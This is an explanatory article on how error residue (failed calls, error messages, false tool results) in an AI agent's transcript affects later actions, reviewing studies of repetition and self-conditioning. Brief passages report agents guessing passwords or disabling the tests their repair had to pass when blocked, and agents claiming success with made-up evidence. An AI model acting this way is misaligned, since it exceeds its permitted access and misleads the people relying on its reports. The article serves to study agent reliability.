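# How past errors in an AI agent's context mislead it: failed attempts, error messages and tool results

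## How an agent's mistakes stay in its context

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Coding agents, which edit files and run tests, work this way, and so do agents that search the web or handle customer requests. From one step to the next, the model works only from the text in its context, which contains standing instructions, the user's request, and a record of the agent's past actions, reasoning and results, called the transcript.

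When an agent's action fails, the failed attempt stays in the transcript, along with the error message and any wrong result that a tool returned as if it were right. We call this leftover material error residue. It can help the model, since it contains what the agent has learned about the problem. It can also lead the model to repeat a call that just failed, stay close to a rejected draft, or build on a false result.

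### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. According to *How tool use works*, in Anthropic's Claude documentation, the model never runs anything on its own. It writes a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, and other software carries out the request. That software, called the harness, also decides what text the model receives next.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the instructions, the list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a final answer, which ends the loop, or a tool call. After a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. A single user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

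Ji (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, an essay on building the agent Manus, describes the same cycle in terms of actions and observations, an observation being whatever came back from the action. In symbols:

C(t+1) = C(t) + (action, observation)

Here C(t) is the context at step t, and the plus sign means that the harness adds the new pair at the end. The context at any step is therefore the original prompt followed by every action and observation since. Because the formula has no term for removing anything, a mistake the agent makes at step 5 is in the context the model reads at step 6, and is still there at step 50.

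Cost is one reason harnesses rarely edit earlier parts of the context. Providers store the computation for the start of a prompt and reuse it when the next prompt begins identically. If a single token (a word or piece of a word) changes, the stored computation can't be reused from that point on. Bolin explains that Codex therefore keeps each old prompt as an exact prefix of the new one. Ji reported in July 2025 that a million tokens of stored input to Claude Sonnet cost $0.30, against $3 for fresh input, and that Manus processed about 100 tokens for every token it generated. At those prices, if a harness deletes an early failed call from a long transcript, everything after it costs ten times as much to process on the next request. Ji advises against changing past actions and observations.

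Transcripts get shorter when space runs out. Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle at once. Past a set threshold, Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version, a step called compaction. OpenAI's announcement of a later model, *GPT-6 Astra*, introduces another way for Codex to preserve and retrieve context when the window fills. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) documents OpenDev, an open-source coding agent that starts to replace older tool results with short references once the window is 80% full, and summarises the conversation only at 99%. It leaves the most recent results intact, so an error from a few steps ago stays in the context, and in a short session so does every other error.

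Each message in the context also has a role, a label that marks where the text came from. OpenAI's interface uses system, developer, user and assistant, in decreasing order of the weight the model should give them. The assistant role marks the model's own earlier output. Many interfaces have a separate tool role for tool results, the text that a tool returns after a call. Anthropic's interface puts this text in a message with the user role and marks it there as a tool result. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* shows how a harness can report a failure by setting an error flag and passing on a text such as "ConnectionError: the weather service API is not available (HTTP 500)".

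A tool failure reaches the model only as text in its history. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026), a study of how agents respond to failed calls, starts from this point. An explicit error is a tool failure reported through an error code or a timeout message. A silent fault is a wrong tool result that looks normal. It carries no error flag, and the harness records it as a success.

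### A file edit that goes wrong

In an invented example, an online shop subtracts a customer's discount twice, and its owner asks a coding agent to fix the bug. The agent opens the file that calculates prices and finds the line to change. To edit it, the model has to give the edit tool the old line and the new one, and the tool searches the file for the old line. That line contains a call to `discount(subtotal, customer)`, but the model gives it as `discount(customer, subtotal)`, so the tool finds no match and returns an error, "content not found".

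Bui describes models that reconstruct code from memory when they should copy it, and get details such as spacing or indentation wrong. An early version of OpenDev's edit tool accepted only exact matches and matches that differed in spacing, and it produced more "content not found" errors than anything else in the system.

The agent tries again. It changes the indentation but leaves the two arguments in the wrong order, and gets the same error. Then it rereads the file and copies the line correctly, and the edit succeeds.

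The edit introduces a new bug that makes customers who aren't members pay full price. The agent removed one of the two subtractions because it assumed the other, in the checkout code, applied to everyone, but that one applies only to members. A test exists that would catch this, but when the agent runs the tests, the test tool crashes before it reaches the pricing tests and still prints "all tests passed". With that line in its context, the agent changes the invoice code to match the new prices and tells the owner that the bug is fixed. The shop's code is still wrong, but the transcript would lead anyone to the same conclusion.

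The transcript now contains failed actions, error messages and a false result. The failed actions are the agent's two edit calls with the arguments in the wrong order. They appear under the assistant role, in the same format the model will use for its next edit. The error messages are the edit tool's two replies. They are accurate but vague. "Content not found" does not identify which part of the line was wrong, so the model's second guess, indentation, was reasonable. The false result is the line about the tests. It does not look like a mistake, and it did the most harm of the three because the agent made further changes based on it.

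The agent's chance of repeating its first edit depends partly on how the model chooses each token. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose that after `discount(` it gives 60% to `customer`, 35% to `subtotal` and 5% to everything else. Under greedy decoding, the model always takes the most likely token, so it writes `customer` every time. Under sampling, it draws a token at random according to these probabilities, so it writes `subtotal`, which is correct, about one time in three.

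If the harness retries with exactly the same context, greedy decoding produces the same failed edit, provided that the computer does its arithmetic the same way each time, so only a change in the context can produce a different action. Sampling can avoid repeating the failure by chance. Most agents in use sample, which is one reason Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing them, recommends several trials of each task. Experimenters often prefer repeatable output. Woo and colleagues used an engine that reproduces the same tokens for the same request, so that any change in the model's next action had to come from the change they had made to its context. They acknowledge that this setup does not test how the model behaves when it samples.

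### Long contexts and hard tasks

An agent often performs badly late in a long, troubled session. The errors in its transcript are one possible cause, but two others produce much the same behavior.

One is length. Researchers call the loss of accuracy in long contexts "context rot". Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that they became increasingly unreliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. Researchers disagree about the cause. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, attribute the loss to length itself, because the models they tested lost accuracy even when the added text was blank space or was hidden from the model. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disagrees for tasks that involve looking up a fact. One small model answered almost perfectly with 32,000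 tokens of neutral filler, but its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when the filler was replaced with statements in the same form as the right one, some of which contradicted it. Liu also argues that hiding text is a poor test of length, because it leaves a kind of gap between positions that never occurs in training.

Liu's models were tiny by current standards and the task was artificial, so the numbers will not apply to a modern agent. But if the result holds more widely, the effects of length and residue are harder to separate than they seem. The failed edits in the shop example are closer to Liu's contradicting statements than to filler, because they are conflicting versions of a line that also appears, correctly, in the file contents the agent read.

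In the newest models, performance declines much less as inputs get longer, at least on retrieval tasks. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 57.5% on a retrieval test with inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens. The programmer Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% at that length on OpenAI's eight-needle benchmark, in which the model must find particular items in a mass of similar text, and 96.3% on inputs of up to a million tokens. Performance still drops on tasks that require more than retrieval. On GraphWalks, where the model traces connections through a network written out as text, Anthropic's Mythos 5 fell from 91.1 at 256,000 tokens to 79.4 at a million, according to the website Agentpedia, which took the figures from Anthropic's documentation.

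The other cause is lack of skill. Some tasks are too hard for a given agent, and it will fail at them however clean its context is. An agent can therefore fail more often after an error even when the error has left no residue. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of its tasks and 10% of the time on the other half, so that half of all first attempts fail. Nine in ten of those failures are on the hard tasks. If the agent retries the failed tasks with no trace of the first attempt in its context, it will fail 82% of the time, compared with 50% on first attempts.

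Data from real agents are open to the same doubt. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that answer difficult questions by searching many documents. As their transcripts grew, the agents more often gave up or settled for a wrong answer they were unsure of. Among transcripts of similar length, they did so more often when a larger share of the steps had been fruitless. This suggests that residue has an effect separate from length. But questions that produce many fruitless steps are probably also harder, and comparing transcripts of similar length does not control for difficulty. A more convincing test would stop an agent partway through a task and let it continue from that point both with the residue and without it, ideally replacing the removed text with neutral text of the same length.

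### Evidence and a source of further error

Ji's essay gives harness builders reasons both to keep failed attempts in an agent's context and to remove them. Ji thinks it is a mistake to hide errors by cleaning up the record and trying again, as many developers want to. "Erasing failure removes evidence," Ji writes, and a model that sees a failed action becomes less likely to choose a similar one. But Ji also warns that language models are excellent mimics. An agent reviewing twenty résumés, for instance, tends to repeat its earlier actions simply because the context is full of them. The two points conflict because a failed action left in the context is both evidence against similar actions and an example the model may imitate. Ji offers both points as lessons from practice, without measurements.

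In the example of the shop's price file, the model assigned a 60% probability to the wrong argument before its first edit. After two failures, its context contains two error messages, which should lower that probability, and two copies of the wrong line, which may raise it. We can't tell by reasoning alone which effect is larger, and the answer may differ between models. Removing both attempts removes the bad examples but also returns the probability to 60%. If the model always picks the most likely token, it would then write the same failed edit a third time.

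A harness can also replace the failed call with a short note on what went wrong, or keep the call and add an explanation after it. Woo and colleagues compare several such arrangements, because removing the failed exchange may discard useful evidence, while keeping it may affect whether the model stops when it should. All of these options require the harness to detect the failure. In the shop example, it would detect the two rejected edits but not the false test result, which would stay in the context unchanged.

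## Repeating the call that has just failed

In the shop example, the failed edits could make another one more or less likely, depending on the balance between the error messages and the copies of the wrong line. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured this balance in six small language models. All six were more likely to write the same call again after the harness had recorded a failed call and its error message, and most of the increase came from the text of the call itself. These models are far smaller than the ones behind commercial agents, and studies of larger models have more mixed results.

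### Corrective gain

Gumaan takes a call that is going to fail and works out how likely the model is to write it, once before the attempt and once after the harness has added the call and its error message to the transcript. The corrective gain, G, is the difference between the logarithms of these probabilities:

G = log p(failed call | context before) − log p(failed call | context after)

The vertical bar means "given". G is positive if the record of the failure has made the call less likely, which is what harness builders hope for, and negative if it has made the call more likely.

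Logarithms are useful here because a call has many tokens, and its probability is the product of all their probabilities. Logarithms turn that product into a sum, which is easier to handle when the numbers are very small. The unit for natural logarithms is the nat. Adding one nat to a log probability multiplies the probability by about 2.7, and adding two multiplies it by about 7.4.

Suppose a call has three tokens, and before the attempt the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The whole call then has a probability of 0.02, with a natural logarithm of −3.91. After the failure the model gives the same tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, so the call's probability is 0.36, which is 18 times as high, with a logarithm of −1.02. G is −3.91 − (−1.02) = −2.89 nats, or −0.96 nats per token.

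A failed call in the transcript can affect the model in two ways. The model can copy the text of the call, and it can take account of the news that the call failed. To separate these, Gumaan measured the probability of the call a third time, with a neutral reply such as "Call recorded" in place of the error message. The copying term is the change in log-probability when the call appears in the transcript with this neutral reply. The meaning term is the further change when the error message takes the neutral reply's place. By definition,

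−G = copying term + meaning term

A model that read the error and acted on it would have a large negative meaning term.

For SmolLM2-1.7B, the largest model in the study, the copying term averaged 11.67 nats and the meaning term 2.24 nats, so G is −(11.67 + 2.24) = −13.91 nats. Having the failed call in context made an exact repeat about 117,000 times as likely, and the error message made it another nine times as likely, for a total factor of about 1.1 million. The factors can be this large because the exact text of a long, wrong call is extremely improbable without the earlier call in context. Per token, the gain was −0.71 nats, so each token became about twice as likely.

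### Six small models

Gumaan used two test environments. One simulates an office, with twelve tools for files, contacts, calendars, messages and unit conversion. Each failing call is a correct call with a typical mistake added, such as `find_contacts` where the tool's name is `find_contact`, or a date written as "September 19, 2026" where the tool needs 2026-09-19. The other consists of short Python exercises, where the failed action is a whole function with one mistake in it and the error message is the one the Python interpreter printed.

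Gumaan tested six models from the SmolLM2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families, with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, and gave them all the same prepared mistakes. Larger models make rarer and harder mistakes, so if each model had been tested on its own, any difference between models might have come from the mistakes. At this stage, Gumaan fed the models each call and recorded the probability they gave to every token, without having them generate any text.

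On the office tasks, G averaged −17.38 nats, or −1.03 nats per token, which makes each token about 2.8 times as likely. G was negative on at least 90% of the items for every model. Gumaan ran the Python exercises with only the three smallest models. There the total was much larger in magnitude, at −73.55 nats, because a function is much longer than a tool call, but G per token was again close to −1.

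Copying accounted for 83% of the effect on the office tasks. The meaning term was positive for all six models there, so the error message itself made the failed call slightly more likely. Gumaan suggests this is because an explanation of the error has to name the tool and the argument again. Python's error messages had some of the intended effect, but apparently much less influence than the text of the failed attempt. For SmolLM2-360M, they lowered the log-probability of the failed function by 0.67 nats, while copying raised it by 71.02 nats.

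An error message is longer than the neutral reply, "Call recorded", so length could account for part of the meaning term. When Gumaan padded the neutral reply to the same length, the meaning term fell only from 2.84 to 2.43 nats, and the copying term did not shrink.

Copying might also raise the probability of calls that resemble the failed one, including the correct call, which often differs from it in a single argument. The correct call did become more likely, by 4.30 nats on average, but the failed call gained 17.38, so the difference between them shifted by about 13 nats in favor of the failed call. Gumaan also compared the failed call with three alternatives, one correct and two wrong. If the model had to choose among these four, its probability of choosing the failed call would rise from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterwards.

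A real agent can write anything, so Gumaan also checked whether greedy decoding would reproduce the failed call token for token. It never did before the failure, but did on 19% of items afterwards. The rate was 43% for the smallest model and 27% for SmolLM2-1.7B, but zero for Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, despite their gains of −21.50 and −12.41 nats. A call can become a million times as likely and still be less likely than another call. Corrective gain therefore measures pressure towards repetition, but is a poor guide on its own to how often an agent will repeat a failed call.

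Gumaan attributes the copying to induction heads, components that earlier researchers found in language models. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the text the model is writing and makes the model more likely to repeat what followed it. This explanation fits the results, but Gumaan measured only the models' outputs, not the activity of induction heads.

### Changing the record of the failure

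If copying is the main cause, a better error message should help very little, and removing the text of the call should help a lot. Gumaan tested several such changes on two of the models, SmolLM2-135M and Qwen2.5-0.5B.

Changing the wording of the error had almost no effect. Cutting the message to a bare category name or adding a hint about the right argument changed the log-probability of repeating the call by less than 0.3 nats. An instruction in the system prompt not to repeat a failed call changed it by 0.07 nats, which is indistinguishable from zero.

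Further copies of the call had a clearer effect. Compared with one failure, two failures of the same call made another repeat 3.33 nats more likely, and three made it 4.03 nats more likely. An agent that is already stuck therefore becomes more likely to stay stuck. Error messages that quote the failed call, as Python's often do, also put a second copy in the context. This made a repeat 0.71 nats more likely on average, but nearly all of the increase came from the 135-million-parameter model. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the change was 0.10 nats and could easily have been chance.

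Replacing the failed call with a short description was the most effective change to the transcript, for example saying that a call to `create_event` had failed because an argument was badly formatted. The harness can write this from its own error data without calling a model. Across all six models, the description removed 76% of the effect, and exact repeats under greedy decoding fell to zero in five models and 2% in the sixth. On the two models in Gumaan's detailed tests, a bare note that attempt 1 had failed worked slightly better than the full description, so the benefit came from leaving out the call and not from the diagnosis. Even with the description, the failed call was still about 60 times as likely as before the attempt.

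A harness can also leave the transcript unchanged and block repeated calls during decoding. Gumaan's decoder ban keeps a list of failed calls. When the model has written all but the last token of a listed call, the ban sets that token's probability to zero. It doesn't block an earlier token because a corrected call usually begins the same way as the failed one. In the shop example, banning the first token of the wrong edit would have ruled out the right edit too.

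### Letting the agent run

These measurements concern a single decision. To see what happens over a whole task, Gumaan let Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, attempt 24 office tasks with up to six steps each, using greedy decoding. The agent now made its own mistakes. Gumaan repeated the tasks with six versions of the harness:

| What the harness did after a failure | Tasks solved | Failed actions identical to an earlier failed one | Runs that ended in a loop |
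|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Kept both and added a "do not repeat" instruction | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replaced the call with a description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Deleted the call and the error | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Kept both and banned the call at the decoder | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Used the description and the ban together | 33% | 7% | 4% |

Deleting the failure produced by far the most repetition. This is expected with greedy decoding, because deletion restores the context that led to the failed call. The 80% figure is also close to the maximum for such short runs. If the agent's first call works and its other five all fail in the same way, four of the five failures are repeats. Because the result depends on greedy decoding, it does not show that clean restarts are a bad idea in general.

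The decoder ban cut exact repeats to 8%, but the agent did not solve any more tasks. One run shows why. The agent has to convert 88 kilometers to miles and save the result in a file. It converts the distance correctly but tries to save it with a call that the harness can't parse. With the ordinary transcript, it writes this call five times. Under the ban, it can't finish the call in the same way, so it adds an argument containing part of the error message. The new calls also fail, and the agent keeps making them until it runs out of steps.

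On the same task, the agent also wrote the failed call five times when the harness had replaced it with a description. It no longer had the call to copy, but it still had the goal and the list of tools that had led it there. This may be why the description and the ban together reduced repetition slightly more than either did alone.

None of the changes aimed at the text of the failed call improved the success rate. Gumaan points out that 18% of this model's actions were ordinary prose where the harness required a tool call. Sometimes the model wrote that it had canceled a meeting without calling the cancellation tool. A model this weak gains little from the steps it saves by not repeating failed calls.

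The "do not repeat" instruction, by contrast, raised the success rate from 42% to 58%, but its effect on repetition could not be distinguished from zero. The agent also finished sooner, writing an average of 47 tokens per task instead of 67. Gumaan offers no firm explanation. The gain amounts to four more tasks out of 24, and only a larger test could show whether it is reliable.

### Exact repeats in larger models

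Gumaan's models were all small, and the effect was weaker in the larger ones. Within the SmolLM2 family, the gain was −1.21 nats per token at 135 million parameters, −0.93 at 360 million and −0.71 at 1.7 billion. The change came from weaker copying, since the meaning term stayed about the same. A straight line fitted to the gains of all six models against the logarithm of their size reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters. Gumaan reports this number mainly to warn against using it. Leaving out one model at a time moves the crossing point anywhere from 20 to 79 billion, and the models differ in training as well as size.

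Results from somewhat larger models suggest that the problem doesn't simply carry over to them. Woo and colleagues gave six models of 7 to 35 billion parameters a temporary error, where the right response was to repeat the call. With the error left in the tool result, five of the six repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never did. The sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, repeated it in 98% of cases. The copying pressure may still exist in the other five, as it did in the two small models that never repeated a call exactly, but it did not determine what they did next.

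However, larger and more capable agents don't always avoid exact repeats. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) tested agents that answer questions by searching databases and Wikipedia. On one set of questions, Gemini 3 Flash made at least one call identical to an earlier one in 45.5% of cases, and GPT-5-mini did so in 39.5%. Both are reasoning models, which write out extended reasoning before they act. The study's two non-reasoning models, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-235B, repeated a call in less than 1% of cases. These figures include repeats of calls that had succeeded as well as those that had failed. But when Otani and colleagues made the search tool fail more often, the figure for Gemini 3 Flash rose to 66.9%.

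In one of their examples, Gemini 3 Flash has to find out whether the film director John Schlesinger was also a writer and producer. Three searches fail, each with slightly different wording, and the fourth is identical to the third. The reasoning before each search reads as if the model were just starting the task. The model seems to be working out the same call again from the same question rather than copying it, although one example isn't enough to show this. Agents repeated calls much less often when they wrote a complete plan at the start and revised it only after a failure. With this approach, Gemini 3 Flash repeated a call in 5.9% of cases on the same questions. Otani and colleagues suspect that having to plan all the remaining steps leads the model to reconsider its approach.

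Exact repeats are also more common in runs that fail. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) labeled the steps of 120 runs by three earlier coding agents. In RepairAgent, which used GPT-3.5, 11.3% of actions in failed runs repeated the action just before them, compared with 5.3% in successful runs. The other two agents showed the same pattern at lower rates. *SciAgentGym* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tool use, found that weaker models tended to stay in such loops while the best ones got out of them. Neither result shows that repetition causes failure, since hard tasks could lead to both repetition and failure.

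Some endless loops are caused by the harness rather than by the model's choice of words. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched the source code of 6,549 agent projects and identified 68 cases in which the harness could loop forever. In one, the harness keeps asking the model for a plan until it gets one it can parse, with no limit on attempts. A harness like this needs a retry limit whatever model it runs.

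### Repeating an approach in different words

An agent can get stuck trying different versions of an idea that has already failed, and counting identical calls does not detect this.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave eight models software repairs they could not complete without outside help, for example because the files were read-only. In 98.6% of runs the agent gathered enough evidence to know it was blocked, on average within eight steps. It then made another 39 calls on average, and in about a third of runs it continued to the 80-step limit.

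In one version of the test, the service that runs the agent's commands stops working early on, and every further command returns the same connection error. A retry or two is reasonable, so Chen and colleagues started counting only after three such errors in a row. Kimi K2.5 then made about 71 more calls, and 79% of them were exact repeats of calls it had made since the third error. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 74 more calls, but only 6% were exact repeats. The two GPT-5.6 models made 15 to 17 more calls, about 5% of them repeats. Kimi and Haiku were equally stuck, but a harness that looked for identical calls would have caught Kimi quickly and rarely flagged Haiku. Chen and colleagues warn that differently worded calls may still follow the same strategy.

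Chen and colleagues added a tool for asking a person for help, along with instructions on when to use it. Gemini 3.5 Flash's further calls fell from 37, 73% of them repeats, to three, with almost no repeats. Its transcript contained the same connection errors as before, so those errors alone can't explain the earlier repeats, and the agent's other options also mattered. Kimi, given the same tool, still made 45 further calls, 82% of them repeats.

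A change of approach isn't always an improvement. In 3.8% of all blocked runs without the help tool, the agent tried something it should not have, such as guessing passwords or disabling the tests its repair had to pass.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what agents do after a serious mistake. The study tested seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 89 command-line tasks. Each model ran in three harnesses, which produced 1,184 failed runs. For each failed run, a language model drafted labels, and two people read the whole transcript and decided the final ones. They marked the decisive error (the one that determined the outcome), the point after which the agent never got back on course, and the first visible sign of trouble. In the median run, the decisive error came at step 7 and the first visible sign at about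 step 16.

Zhao and colleagues call an error unrecoverable if the agent did not in fact recover from it, even if it might have. They sorted the failed runs by what the agent mostly did from that point on, and counted every later step as wasted:

| What the agent mostly did | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
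| Tried to repair the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Kept to the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claimed success with made-up evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Keeping to the same approach most closely matches what Gumaan's models did, and it was the main behavior in only 15% of failed runs. But these runs were long, and they accounted for 29% of the wasted steps. Repairing the wrong problem took up even more of the wasted steps. An agent doing this responds to its errors and tries new things, but it has misjudged the cause, so each repair makes sense given its diagnosis but fixes nothing.

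One of their examples combines both kinds of repetition. An agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro has to set up a shared directory. Its first command starts with `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights, and fails with an error that `sudo` does not exist on the machine. The agent takes this to mean that it lacks permission. Its next two commands differ from the first, but both still use `sudo` for part of the work. It then writes that it will manage without `sudo`, but repeats the previous command unchanged. It eventually creates the directory in the wrong place. The location of its home folder indicates that it already had administrator rights and did not need `sudo`.

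Replacing the failed commands with a description would have removed the text the agent copied. But the transcript would still have contained the agent's statement that it lacked permission, and its later commands were based on that statement. Mistaken assumptions like this were the most common cause of decisive errors in the study, at 30.7%.

Of the successful runs, 71% included at least one error that the agent recovered from, usually within about five steps. Successful and failed runs produced visible error signals about equally often, but the agent responded to at least one of them in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed runs, counting only signals that came before recovery became impossible. Differences in task difficulty may explain part of this gap. Zhao and colleagues observed their agents without changing the transcripts, so we can't tell from their figures how many of the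 wasted steps the agents would have taken even without failed attempts in their context.

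## Earlier errors that make later errors more likely

An earlier mistake can make later ones more likely even when the agent has no failed call to copy and no wrong approach to stick to. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a long series of easy additions. The more of the earlier answers in the transcript were wrong, the less accurately the models answered the next one. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Accuracy falls because of the earlier errors, even though the new step is no harder and the model has everything it needs to get it right.

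### If errors were independent

The simplest model of a long task assumes that there is no such effect. The agent gets each step right with the same probability p, whatever happened before, and a single mistake ruins the task. The probability of getting H steps right in a row is then p multiplied by itself H times, or p^H. To find how long a task the agent can finish with probability s, set p^H equal to s and take logarithms:

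H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Sinha and colleagues define the horizon length, H, as the length of task an agent can finish at a given success rate. An agent that gets 99% of steps right can finish a task of 69 steps half the time, because the logarithm of 0.5 (−0.693) divided by the logarithm of 0.99 (−0.01005) is 69. At 99.9%, the second logarithm is about −0.001, and H is 693. The horizon becomes ten times as long although accuracy on a single step has risen by less than one percentage point, which is why Sinha and colleagues think that tests made of short questions can make progress look slower than it is.

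Among other simplifications, the formula treats every step as equally difficult, whereas *LEAD* (2026), a study of long reasoning tasks, found that errors concentrate on a few hard steps. This concentration changes the chance of finishing without a mistake, even if average accuracy stays the same. An agent with 99% accuracy on each of 100 steps finishes without a mistake 37% of the time. An agent with perfect accuracy on 98 steps and 50% accuracy on each of the other two also averages 99%, but it finishes without a mistake only 25% of the time.

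The formula also leaves out recovery from errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) models a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or lost for good. In its example, a clean run picks up an error on 3% of steps, and a contaminated run is lost on 5% of steps. After 100 steps, about one run in ten is still going if the agent never recovers, compared with about six in ten if it has a 25% chance of recovering at each step.

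Self-conditioning breaks the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose an agent makes mistakes on 1% of steps until its first mistake, and on 5% of steps after that. Its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is still 37%, because the error rate rises only after the first mistake. But the expected number of mistakes rises from 1 to about 2.5. Self-conditioning therefore doesn't affect the horizon as the formula defines it, but it matters for the many tasks that an agent can still complete after a mistake. In Zhao and colleagues' study of command-line agents, most of the successful runs contained an error that the agent had recovered from.

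### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues designed a task to need no planning or outside knowledge, so that any failure had to come from carrying out the steps. Their prompt contains a dictionary of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. The model starts with a total of zero. In each turn it receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to the total and reports the new total. If the first three words are `alarm` (88), `coach` (−31) and `doubt` (−64), the correct answers are 88, 57 and −7.

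They scored the answers in two ways. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the model updated its total correctly in a given turn, even if the total it started from was wrong. Suppose the model reports 67 after `coach` and then 3 after `doubt`. The total of 3 is wrong, but the update is correct because 67 − 64 = 3.

Without this second measure, one early slip would make every later answer wrong, and errors would seem to cause new errors simply because a wrong value was carried forward. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data analyses, uses the term cascade error for a step done correctly on a wrong value from an earlier turn. Cascade errors were the largest category of long-horizon error in that benchmark. In self-conditioning, by contrast, the agent gets the new step itself wrong.

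The first tests used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, which means its accuracy averaged at most about 95.5% per turn. By the formula, a model with perfect step accuracy should never fail. Self-conditioning can't explain these failures, because task accuracy counts only the first mistake in each run.

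The models were almost perfect when they only had to look up a number or only had to add two numbers. Accuracy declined slowly when they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, and it declined faster on the full task, where they also had to look the numbers up. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is keeping a value up to date while doing something else.

### Planting errors in the history

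Turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on. Earlier mistakes could have contributed to this drop, but so could the growing length of the context. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what fraction were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

If the history contains no errors, any drop in performance between the first turn and turn 100 must come from the history's length. A history with errors has the same number of turns in the same format, so any further drop must come from the errors.

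Both causes lowered accuracy. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose.

Larger models stayed much more accurate as the task got longer. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were right, but they too lost accuracy as the share of wrong answers rose. By contrast, Gumaan found that the tendency to copy a failed call weakened with size within the SmolLM2 family. The two results are compatible because copying can't account for self-conditioning in this task, where both the right and wrong totals usually change from turn to turn.

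Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models pick up a more general pattern. Language models are trained to produce likely continuations of a text, and a column of wrong answers is likely to continue with another wrong answer. Larger models are better at picking up patterns from their context, which would explain why size doesn't help. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because it measured only the models' answers.

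### Models that reason first

When Sinha and colleagues switched on the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. They suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, may have weakened its tendency to continue whatever pattern is in its context. Another possible reason is that the setup deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model worked out each turn afresh. The reasoning they inspected did not refer back to earlier answers.

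Gemma3 models that were asked to think step by step still became less accurate as the error rate in the history rose. Telling the models to check their previous total before continuing did not help much either. Gemma3 improved at first, but its accuracy collapsed once the checks filled up its context. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Gemma3-12B stayed accurate for longer when it saw only the most recent turns, but this works only because the next step needs just the last total.

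Reasoning also increased how much a model could do in one turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words a model could take at once and still add up their values with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could handle no more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the steps were independent, the horizon formula with s = 0.8 would give GPT-5 an accuracy of about 99.99% per step.

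These findings apply to a task where every step is easy and the earlier answers are short. Reasoning does not protect a model from every kind of earlier error, as *Contextual Drag* (2026) found with wrong drafts of the same problem. Newer models also do worse on longer tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write code for working 3D worlds, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code each scored roughly a fifth as high on 13-step tasks as on short ones. Astra declined least when it ran in Codex. We can't tell from these scores how much of the decline comes from self-conditioning, since length and cascade errors would also lower scores on longer tasks.

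### A counter that keeps its place

In October 2026, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) described a long task in which a model from the same family never got one part wrong. The model, Qwen3-8B, processed a ledger of 400 records without reasoning. For each record, it had to write the number of records so far, copy a code in capitals, add two numbers and copy a random token. If it had already seen the code, it had to report a duplicate instead. Its own answers, including mistakes, stayed in the transcript.

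Serval ran the task 20 times on each of two machines, for a total of 8,000 steps per machine. The counter was right every time on both, even though the transcript contained other errors. The model got the code or the sum wrong on about 0.7% of the steps that required them. This is a weak test of self-conditioning, because the errors were rare and none of them was in the counter.

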